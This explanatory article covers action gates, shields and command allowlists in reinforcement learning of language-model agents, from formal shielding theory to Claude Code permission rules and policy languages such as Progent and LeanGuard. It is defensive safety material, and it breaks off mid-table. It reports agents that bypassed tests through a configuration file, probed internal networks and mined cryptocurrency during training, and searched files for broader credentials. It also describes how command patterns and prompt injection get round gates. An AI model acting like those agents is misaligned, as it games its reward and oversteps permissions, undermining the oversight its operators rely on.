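# Command allowlists, action shields and permission gates in the reinforcement learning of language-model agents

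## What are agentic reinforcement learning and action gates?

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model by reward on multi-step tasks in which the model acts through commands and tools. A language model on its own only generates text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, called a harness, that picks commands out of the text, runs them and adds the results to the text the model reads next. During training, the agent attempts many tasks, and developers score each attempt and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

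An action gate is a mechanism that inspects a proposed action and allows, blocks, replaces or holds it before it runs. Examples include a list of permitted commands and an approval prompt shown to a programmer. A shield is a stricter kind of gate, which engineers compute from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment. Research on shields for reinforcement learning dates from about 2018 and began with computer games, while command lists and approval prompts are everyday features of deployed coding agents. Much less published work trains a language-model agent behind a gate, so a good deal of what follows is pieced together from shield research and the use of gates in deployed coding agents.

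### One episode of a coding agent

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score, including every action and result in between. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs such episodes in sandboxes, using 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs of coding agents in two weeks. A sandbox is a computing environment with its own files and programs, which the trainer creates for one job and then deletes.

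Each task comes with an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature), a copy of the project's code at a fixed point in its history, the software the project needs, and a set of tests. Suppose the issue is that a calendar library rejects 29 February. The trainer opens a sandbox and gives the model a prompt containing the issue. The model generates reasoning and then a command, perhaps `grep -rn "february" src/`, which searches the source files for that word. The harness runs the command and appends the matching lines to the conversation, and the model uses the updated conversation to generate its next command. Files and background processes persist between calls, so an edit made at turn 5 is still there at turn 50.

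In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, the coding agent has only one kind of action, executing a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). It uses shell commands to read and edit files, compile the project and run the tests, and an episode takes tens to hundreds of calls.

When the agent stops, Amazon's trainer extracts the patch (the difference between the original and edited files) and applies it in a second sandbox, where it runs the tests that produce the reward. Yan and colleagues leave test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Only the patch is graded, so anything else the agent did in the first sandbox, safe or unsafe, has no direct effect on the score.

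### From the score to the model's weights

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a training framework from Huawei, write this loop out in symbols. The state $s_t$ is the project's files and the interaction so far, as they stand at turn $t$. The model reads only the context $c_t$, a text that the harness produces from part of the state. The action $a_t$ is the text that the model generates at that turn, including the command. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability that the model generates a given action in a given context, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Coding tasks of this kind give one reward at the end, 1 if the checks pass and 0 if they fail, so the return equals that reward, $r$.

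A pass on an easy task tells the trainer less than a pass on a hard one. Du and colleagues therefore run a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compare them with each other. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

The tiny constant $\delta$ only prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58.

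The policy-gradient update then changes the weights in the direction that makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average attempts less so. In its basic form, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of change to the weights that most increases the probability of the action taken. Training multiplies this gradient by the advantage, so the update raises that probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Du and colleagues use a refinement that limits how much one update can change the policy.

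Only text that the model generated enters the inner sum. Command output stays in the context but adds nothing to the loss. As Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, a model that trains on tool output learns to invent the output and skip the call. When a gate blocks an action, the agent gets a denial message instead of a result. This message also stays in the context and adds nothing to the loss, so the model can learn to react to it without learning to write it.

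Because the formula assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, training reinforces every command in a passing episode equally, including a careless deletion that happened not to harm the patch.

### Why exploration is hazardous

Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, or trying actions whose consequences are still uncertain. Language models explore through sampling, in which the trainer draws several attempts from the policy, and some of them contain commands that nobody anticipated. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during learning or afterwards. Penalising unsafe actions helps, but the penalty comes after the action. The problem of learning without doing serious damage along the way is called safe exploration.

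Unlike an agent in a video game, an agent with a shell, a network connection or an account on someone's server can do damage that a reset doesn't undo, and it gets a very large number of chances. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of DeepSeek's platform for training and evaluation serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. If a destructive command appeared in one sandbox in 100,000 (an invented rate, for illustration), that would be 30 a day. Even if training later drove the rate to zero, it would not undo the earlier commands.

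The model doesn't always learn from the damage it causes. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, so a harmful command in a group of eight failures goes uncorrected. Du and colleagues also give zero weight to attempts that end in an infrastructure failure. This is sensible when the model isn't at fault, but if the agent's own command broke the server and the trainer classified the episode as an infrastructure failure, the model would learn nothing from that command.

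Huang and colleagues describe cases from production, several of which began with ordinary commands. One agent ran a text search from the root of the file system. The search reached a special system file, triggered a bug in the kernel (the core of the operating system) and crashed it. Another agent ran `yes`, a program that prints the same line forever, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of output. In a security exercise, an agent ran attack commands inside its own container instead of on a separate target machine, and crashed its own kernel. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report from Alibaba on training a coding model, describes more worrying behaviour. During training, agents probed internal networks and mined cryptocurrency, although neither was part of any task. The team found out from firewall alerts. These observations come from real agentic training, but they are anecdotes, and neither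 report gives a rate per episode.

Verma's rule is never to train such agents on a live system. In his scheme, the agent trains in a sandbox or against mock services and cannot take irreversible actions. Those actions become available only in production, with limits on scope and rate, and a person must confirm the risky ones. The rule is based on practice rather than experiment, but it is hard to dispute.

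Sandboxes do not fully solve the problem, though, because they do not always isolate the model. At Amazon, the model's code runs as root (with full administrative rights) in containers that share a kernel with other jobs. When Yan and colleagues tested six sandboxes labelled to deny internet access, all six reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software installed the block. A model can also learn bad habits in a disposable sandbox. Deleting a folder there does no harm, so the training update does not discourage it, and the model may later delete a folder that somebody needs.

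### Where the gate sits

A gate goes between the model's output and the machine. For example, the command `rm -rf build` deletes the folder `build` and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Programmers often run it, because compiling the project creates the folder again. It does serious damage only if someone has kept hand-written files there. A gate can respond to a command like this in five ways.

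| Response | What happens on the machine | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | The folder disappears | The normal output, here empty |
| Hide it from the options | Nothing, since the model cannot select the deletion | No message; the model generates some other action |
| Replace it | A different command runs, for example one that moves the folder to a trash directory | The output of the replacement |
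| Refuse it | Nothing | A denial message, perhaps with a reason |
| Hold it for approval | Nothing until an approver decides | The output after a yes, a denial after a no |

Hiding has to happen before the model samples its action. The other four responses come afterwards.

Research on shields has concentrated on pre-shields, which hide unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and post-shields, which replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In the running example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone on a small grid can move north, east, south or west, so the shield can check all four moves in advance. An agent using a shell can choose from too many possible commands for a shield to check each one this way.

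Deployed coding agents rely on the remaining responses. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can write rules that allow a command, deny it or ask first. Denying the whole shell tool hides it from the model. A narrower rule such as `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available and refuses matching commands when the model attempts them. Hiding a single command inside the shell would be harder than hiding the whole tool, because it would require some control over the text generation itself. When a person refuses an action awaiting approval and types a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the model continues working. A refusal without a comment normally ends the turn. In training, a similar choice would determine whether an episode continues or ends after a block.

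Holding an action for approval is hard to fit into training because people can't answer prompts from millions of sandboxes. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated user instead. Their agents trained in an artificial tool environment that returned a random yes or no when an agent asked for confirmation. For sensitive requests, the reward depended on whether the agent asked and then obeyed the answer. However, the agent has to choose to ask, whereas a strict permission gate holds the action whether or not the agent asks.

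Isolation limits what a running process can reach, whatever command started it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a setup in which the user defines which files and network domains shell commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits. An action gate instead checks a proposed action before it runs, so it can stop the agent from deleting a folder it is allowed to modify, provided that the gate recognises the action as a deletion.

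### Three questions about gated training

A gate in the training loop can let a harmful action through, which is a missed hazard, or stop a harmless one, which is a false block. Anthropic gives an example of a small script that denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`. The script would miss `rm -r -f build`, which deletes the same folder as `rm -rf build`. Tightening a rule to reduce missed hazards will often increase false blocks.

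The update needs a reward for every episode, including those in which the gate intervened, so the designer has to decide whether a block should lower it. If it doesn't, the agent can keep proposing forbidden commands with no penalty beyond the wasted turns. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) subtracts a penalty for disallowed tool calls, among other faults. Such a penalty could also discourage legitimate actions that resemble the disallowed ones. If the gate instead replaces the agent's command with another, the update may raise the probability of the original command even though it never ran.

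Du and colleagues treat the harness as part of the environment, which makes a gate inside the harness part of the environment too. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows mathematically that an environment with a fixed shield is itself an environment, so the usual learning algorithms work on it unchanged. The reward then measures how well the policy does when a gate catches dangerous commands. Releasing the agent without the gate, which is called unshielded deployment, changes the environment, and a high training score does not establish that the agent would avoid those commands by itself.

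## How does a shield work in formal safe reinforcement learning?

Engineers usually compute a shield from its specification and model before training starts. The idea comes from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that hardware and software meet a specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They tested it on small control problems: grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and a hot-water tank.

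### The safety specification

The tank holds up to 100 litres, and the agent controls only its inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether or not the valve is open. The agent has to discover how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, because rapid switching wears it out.

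Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the specification is:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
&\wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
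&\wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line requires the level to stay within bounds. The middle line requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The bottom line sets the same rule for opening.

Any violation of a safety specification like this one shows up within a finite number of steps; an overflow, for example, is visible as soon as it happens. The requirement that the tank eventually reach 60 litres is different, because however long the level stays at 50, it could still rise later. A shield can sometimes support such a goal indirectly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of preventing a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination.

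Software can translate a safety specification into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the actions and observations one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as the sequence breaks a rule. Checking the level limits requires no memory, but for the valve the automaton has to track how recently the setting changed. Alechina and Logan point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture, that the size of the automaton can grow double-exponentially with the length of the specification formula, so in practice specifications have to be short.

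### The environment model

Reinforcement learning usually treats an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A shield of this kind needs only a rough model of which states can follow each state and action, without their probabilities.

Alshiekh and colleagues call this account an abstraction. An observer function $f$ reduces each real state $s$ to a label $f(s)$ containing only what matters for safety, such as the range in which the water level lies. The abstraction is a second automaton, which reads actions and labels. It must accept every sequence that the real environment can produce, but it may also accept sequences that never occur. For the tank, it describes how far the level can move in a second with the valve open or closed, and it omits energy use.

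### The safety game

The next step combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. Each game state $g$ pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment supplies a label $l$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the game moves to the state $\delta(g,l,a)$. The agent wins if the game never leaves the set of safe states $F^g$. Because the environment plays as an opponent, the agent must stay safe under unlikely surges of water as well as likely ones. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

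Some safe states are already lost, because the environment can force a violation from them whatever the agent does. A solver finds these by elimination. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes any in which some label would leave the agent without a good action:

$$W_0 = F^g, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}$$

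When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states form the winning region $W$. From any state in $W$, the agent can stay safe forever.

Alechina and Logan illustrate the elimination with a game of three states, of which only state 2 is unsafe. The agent moves before the environment. From state 1 the environment can force a move to state 2 whatever the agent does, so the solver removes state 1. In state 0 the action `stay` keeps the game in state 0, while `go` can lead to state 1. The winning region $W$ is therefore state 0 alone, and `stay` is the only permitted action. Because the environment moves second, an action can have several successors, and the shield allows the action only if all of them are in $W$.

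Once the solver has found $W$, the shield needs very little further work. In Alshiekh and colleagues' order of play, where the label comes first, a pre-shield outputs the set of permitted actions:

$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l) = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A} : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

A post-shield receives the agent's choice $a$ as well and outputs a single action:

$$\lambda_{\text{post}}(g,l,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{when } a \in \lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l) \\ b & \text{when it is not, with } b \text{ a preset member of } \lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l) \end{cases}$$

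The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, in which case the shield runs the first safe one. (The trainer can give a replaced choice either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned.)

The resulting shield for the tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The level can therefore reach 99 litres from 93, but it could reach 100 from 94. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time.

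A rule that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could rise only to 99 by the next step. The agent would then have to either overflow the tank or break the three-second rule. The shield prevents this by blocking an action several steps before any violation could occur.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, both shielded and unshielded agents learned an optimal way to run the tank, but the shielded agents learned it sooner. In the car simulation, the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. In the Atari game, the shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same.

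### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that the agent, shield and environment together never produce a sequence of events that violates the specification. The game starts in $W$, every permitted action leads to another state in $W$, and every state in $W$ offers at least one permitted action whatever label comes next. The agent therefore never reaches an error state or runs out of permitted actions.

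The proof holds however the agent learns and however badly it behaves, provided that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do, the shield receives the correct labels, and the starting state is in $W$. If no safe strategy exists from the starting state, there is no shield to compute, and the designer has to relax the specification.

When the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the construction counts this as a win for the agent. Formally, the safe states of the game are

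$$F^g = (F \times Q_{\mathcal{M}}) \cup (Q \times (Q_{\mathcal{M}} \setminus F_{\mathcal{M}})),$$

where $Q$ and $Q_{\mathcal{M}}$ are the states of the safety automaton and the abstraction, and $F$ and $F_{\mathcal{M}}$ are their non-error states. The part after the union sign contains every state in which the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. In the tank example all of these merge into a single "paradise state", which the game never leaves, so from then on the shield permits every action. This makes sense mathematically, since the proof promises nothing about environments outside the model. Alechina and Logan call it a debatable choice, and for a gate that has to deal with surprises it seems a poor one.

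The other guarantee is minimal interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would create a chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. The proof constructs such an environment by giving a nonzero probability to every move the abstraction allows.

Minimal interference still allows false blocks. If the level is 3 litres, the shield blocks closing the valve, even if nobody will draw water for the next three seconds and closing it would do no harm. The guarantee is only that the shield's model could not rule out the danger. A coarser abstraction allows more dangers that cannot occur in reality, which leads to more false blocks. An abstraction that omits a real danger, or an incomplete specification, leads to missed hazards.

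### Shields that accept some risk

A shield with absolute guarantees blocks any action that carries even a tiny probability of unavoidable harm. If wind can occasionally push a drone into a building, such a shield may leave the drone with hardly any moves. Probabilistic shields allow actions whose risk stays below a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested them on the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse. The shields looked only ten steps ahead, because a small risk that recurs forever adds up to near certainty.

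Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$, with $h$ steps to go, as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the remaining steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The pre-shield offers the actions whose risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. If no action meets the threshold, it offers the least risky actions.

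A shield can underestimate risk if it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a four-step process in which the agent can choose, at each step, a harmless action or one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. If the threshold is 0.1, the shield allows the risky action every time, since the agent could always choose harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps meets disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

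*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that in general no shield can keep the overall probability of harm within a limit and also leave every safe policy alone. In its counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, and each place has an action that leads to harm. With a limit of 0.5, a policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the places is safe, but a policy that takes it in both is not. The shield's only information is the place where the agent has arrived, so it can't distinguish between these policies. If it allows the action in both places, it permits the unsafe policy, and if it blocks the action in either place, it interferes with a safe one.

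### The cost of the model

For a long time, shields were awkward to use with ordinary training software. Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, largely solves this for small environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and the library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The user also writes a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model. In one demonstration, agents had to cross a slippery grid beside lava. Two shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

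A shield also needs a model of the environment, and Pranger and Könighofer call building a faithful one a formidable challenge. Their demonstrations avoid this challenge because the library generates the model from the definition of the grid. TempestPy also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

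An agent can learn part of the model from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities during training and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. The method still requires a list, in advance, of every state and which states can follow it. Early on, the data might show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%. If the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Too much caution can stop the agent from collecting the data that would show whether the risk is below the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also replaces exact probabilities with ranges learned from samples.

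A shield is also limited by what its model can express. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield can keep a drone out of a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the camera software recognises an obstacle. The survey adds that shields require computing effort and may slow learning, since an agent sometimes learns something useful about its task from unsafe states.

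### From a water tank to a shell

None of these results involves a language model. To build the same kind of shield for a coding agent, an engineer would need an equivalent of each part of the water-tank example.

| Ingredient | Water tank | Shell | API with a fixed set of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set of actions | Open or close | Any text that the shell accepts, with many ways to write the same operation | A short list of tools, but arguments that can be arbitrary text |
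| Observable state | Water level and recent valve settings | Files, processes and remote machines, mostly absent from the command text | Requests and responses, while much of the server's data stays hidden |
| Safety specification | Limits on the level and on switching | Hard to write down, since harm depends on what people need | Easier where an organisation has written procedures |
| Abstraction | Flow rates | A prediction of what arbitrary programs will do | Possible for documented workflows |
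| Solved game | 602 states | Nothing to solve without an abstraction | Feasible over tool names |

A pre-shield is impractical for shell commands because there are too many possible commands, but a post-shield only has to check the command the agent proposes and supply a safe substitute if that command is unsafe. Doing nothing is more often a safe substitute in a shell than when controlling a water tank, where water keeps flowing while the agent waits.

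Missing information is harder to deal with. You can't tell from the text of `rm -rf build` whether the folder holds anything that people need. Shields for partially observable environments stay safe by permitting fewer actions than a fully informed shield would. A shell gate that strictly followed this approach would refuse the deletion every time, unless it could look inside the folder first.

The analogy largely fails at the abstraction, because it is hard to model what a command will do. The command `make` compiles a project by following instructions in the project's files, which the agent may have just edited. To know what `make` will do, the gate would have to predict the behaviour of an arbitrary program, and no procedure can do that in every case. An engineer could write a conservative abstraction in which `make` might do anything, but the shield would then always block `make` and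 almost every other useful command. If the operating system cuts off the network, the abstraction can safely leave out network traffic for every program, but this isolation doesn't help with the files that the agent is supposed to change.

Research on language-model agents has so far produced few substitutes for the abstraction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safety rules, covers only one work on probabilistic safety, *ProbGuard* (2025). *ProbGuard* learns a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and uses it to estimate how likely a run is to avoid the states that experts have marked unsafe. Unlike a shield's model, such a chain mixes the agent's habits with the environment's behaviour, so it becomes less accurate as training changes those habits.

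*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a real shield for a language model, though it works on tools rather than shell commands. It starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking business trips, which a language model translates into temporal logic. One rule forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance, and another forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. The system turns these rules into a finite game over tool names and solves it, so it can block a call that would make compliance impossible later. A separate solver checks arguments such as the class of the ticket. When the shield blocks a call, the denial message quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call.

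Anand and colleagues tested the shield on already trained agents and didn't train any with the shield in place. They measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On a set of banking tasks, the shield raised this share from 0% to 76% for the open model Llama 3.1 and from 37% to 80% for Qwen3. Gains elsewhere were sometimes small, as on retail tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error.

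The mathematics of the game is the same as for the water tank, but the guarantee is weaker. Anand and colleagues say their translation of the manual may contain errors. The shield also depends on a language model to turn written tool results into labels, and if the model labels a distance incorrectly, the shield follows the wrong branch of the game.

### What survives in a command list

A command list can count as a shield too, for a very simple specification. If $\text{match}$ is true whenever a command fits a forbidden pattern, a denylist enforces

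$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{match}$$

This rule judges each command on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the safety automaton for a specification of this form needs only one state besides the error state. The list therefore needs no memory and no model of the environment, and there is no game to solve beyond checking the next command.

Both guarantees hold for this literal rule, because the gate blocks every matching command and nothing else. They hold whatever the model has learned, which is an advantage over safety training alone. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for rule-based checks for the same reason, because training makes violations less likely but can't guarantee that they never happen.

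The guarantees don't cover the designer's real goal, that nobody loses files they need. A rule against `rm -rf` is not correct for that goal, because `rm -r -f build` passes. It doesn't interfere minimally either, since it blocks the deletion of a folder that the next compilation would recreate. A shield's proof uses a model of the environment to show that each blocked action could lead to a violation. A command list has no such model, so only the judgement of whoever wrote the patterns connects the blocked commands to possible violations.

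A designer can do some of the planning by hand, by working out the number 93 and writing a rule that forbids opening the valve above that level. That rule needs only the current reading, but a gate can't enforce the three-second rule without a record of earlier actions. Blocking some dangerous command sequences in a shell also requires such a record.

Still, planning ahead probably matters less in a shell than in a tank. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, but a coding agent can usually stop just before the harmful command. If the gate could recognise that command, blocking it would often be enough. Background processes are an exception because they continue after the agent has stopped, as the runaway `yes` command did on DeepSeek's platform.

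The theorem that ordinary learning algorithms still work behind a fixed shield applies only partly to language-model agents. Alshiekh and colleagues' version assumes that the agent can observe the shield's state. A fixed command list meets this condition because it has no changing state. But a language model observes only part of its environment's state, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training such a model will find the best policy, with or without a gate.

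A denylist permits any command its author didn't anticipate, much as Alshiekh and colleagues' shield permits every action once the environment departs from the model. An allowlist blocks unanticipated commands, which gives up minimal interference but is safer when its author's understanding of the environment is incomplete, provided that the listed commands are themselves harmless.

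## How do command lists, tool permissions and API scopes decide what to block?

Deployed gates often combine allowlists and denylists, so they need an order of precedence for commands that match several rules and a default for commands that match none. In Claude Code, deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules. If a company denies `git push` (which uploads changes to a shared copy of the project) in its centrally managed settings, a programmer can't re-enable it by adding an allow rule. A command that matches no rule normally needs the user's approval.

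### Matching the text of a command

The simplest rules compare the start of a command with fixed text. Suppose a user wants to confirm every upload and adds an ask rule for commands that begin with `git push`. As Anthropic warns in the Claude Code documentation, the rule doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder. To check the full command, the user can add a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call.

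Allow rules have the opposite weakness, because a rule that approves every command beginning with a familiar script name also approves destructive options that its author never thought of. Rules that allow any shell command or any Python script are the worst, because they let an agent do almost everything that the other rules forbid. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, where a language model replaces most approval prompts.

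Where the rules are stored also matters. Claude Code ignores auto-mode settings in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own permissions. The same precaution makes sense in training, where the agent spends the whole episode editing that folder.

### Typed arguments and API scopes

A call to an API tool is easier to check than a shell command because the gate receives the tool's name and each argument separately. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* gives the example of an airline agent's cancellation tool, which takes a user and a ticket. Before the call runs, the gate looks up the ticket in the airline's database and verifies that it belongs to that user, which a text pattern could not do.

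Narrow tools seem to reduce violations even without a gate. In the same study, a GPT-5 agent worked with hospital records, either by composing its own web requests or by using eight fixed-purpose tools. It violated the policy in 39% of tasks with free-form requests and in 23% with the fixed tools. When simulated users tried to provoke violations, these rates rose to 78% and 62%. Task success was slightly lower with the fixed tools (59% against 64%).

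An API scope is a list of permissions attached to a credential, such as an access token. The server checks the scope on every request. If a token only permits reading a project, the server refuses an upload whether the agent runs `git push`, `git -C <dir> push` or its own script.

A scope can't distinguish between good and bad uses of the same permission. A token that permits deleting branches (parallel versions of a project) also permits deleting the wrong one. A scope also restricts only the credential it belongs to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. A narrow scope gives little protection if the agent can find a broader credential in the same sandbox.

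### What a policy rule looks like

Policy languages let developers write more elaborate rules in a notation that software can evaluate. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. This one applies to an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

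The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer to anyone outside the family, the gate holds it until the user approves. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the model about the violation so that it can plan again. Most of the difficulty is in writing the check, a separate Python function. A shell rule might use a function called `is_destructive_cmd`, and its author faces the same problem as the author of a denylist.

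*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to `alice`. Progent checks forbid rules first, then allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

Some rules depend on earlier events, as the three-second rule for the water valve did. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, handle these with a gate written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The gate decides in a context $c$, which contains the proposed call, the relevant records and the history of the episode. A policy consists of permits $\mathcal{P}$, requirements $\mathcal{R}$ and forbids $\mathcal{F}$:

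$$D(c)=\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p\in\mathcal{P}} p(c)\ \wedge \bigwedge_{r\in\mathcal{R}} r(c)\ \wedge \bigwedge_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \neg f(c)\ \wedge\ \text{no error in evaluating } c$$

An action is allowed only if at least one permit rule holds, every applicable requirement holds, and no forbid rule holds. A requirement can depend on earlier events. For example, the agent may have to read an order's status before changing the order.

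The last condition makes the gate fail-closed, meaning it blocks when it lacks information. Without that condition, a rule such as "the order has not been shipped" might be evaluated as true just because the shipping record was missing.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy. As with a shield, the proof doesn't cover mistakes in the policy or in the records supplied to the gate.

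### Who writes the rules

People wrote or at least corrected the rules in most of these systems. LeanGuard's customer-service policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools. A language model drafted them from written instructions, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the drafts by hand.

Wang and colleagues also had a model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. In a test of coding agents, its rules caught 87% of risky programs, but some recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples and so would miss hazards involving other files. For a simulated household robot, o1 turned a guideline about harmful pouring into a ban on pouring anything, which would also block harmless actions such as watering plants.

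Progent has a language model write a new policy for every user task and revise it as the agent learns more. This is convenient but risky, because the model reads tool results that may contain a prompt injection, a hostile instruction planted in an email or web page. Shi and colleagues therefore compare each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the revision takes effect automatically only when

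$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, checks whether a revision would allow a new call for any possible arguments. If it would, the revision needs approval, as 6% of revisions did in one set of tests.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses what appears to be an earlier version of Progent and objects that hostile tool results could lead the system to relax its own restrictions. The solver prevents the system from doing this silently, but an approver still has to refuse the bad requests.

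In Shi and colleagues' main tests, the approver accepted everything, but the success rate of attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Since the solver could not stop an expansion, most of this improvement must have come from the language model's judgement of what each task required. The initial policies alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

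### How much of a policy fits into rules

For agents with a narrow job, rules can cover a large part of the policy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examined policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a hospital-records assistant. After setting aside statements that weren't requirements on the agent, the researchers judged 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%) enforceable by at least one of six kinds of check:

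| Kind of check | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | The ticket must belong to the user who wants to cancel it |
| Schema constraint | A tool call must have the declared format |
| Temporal logic | No other tool works until the user has logged in |
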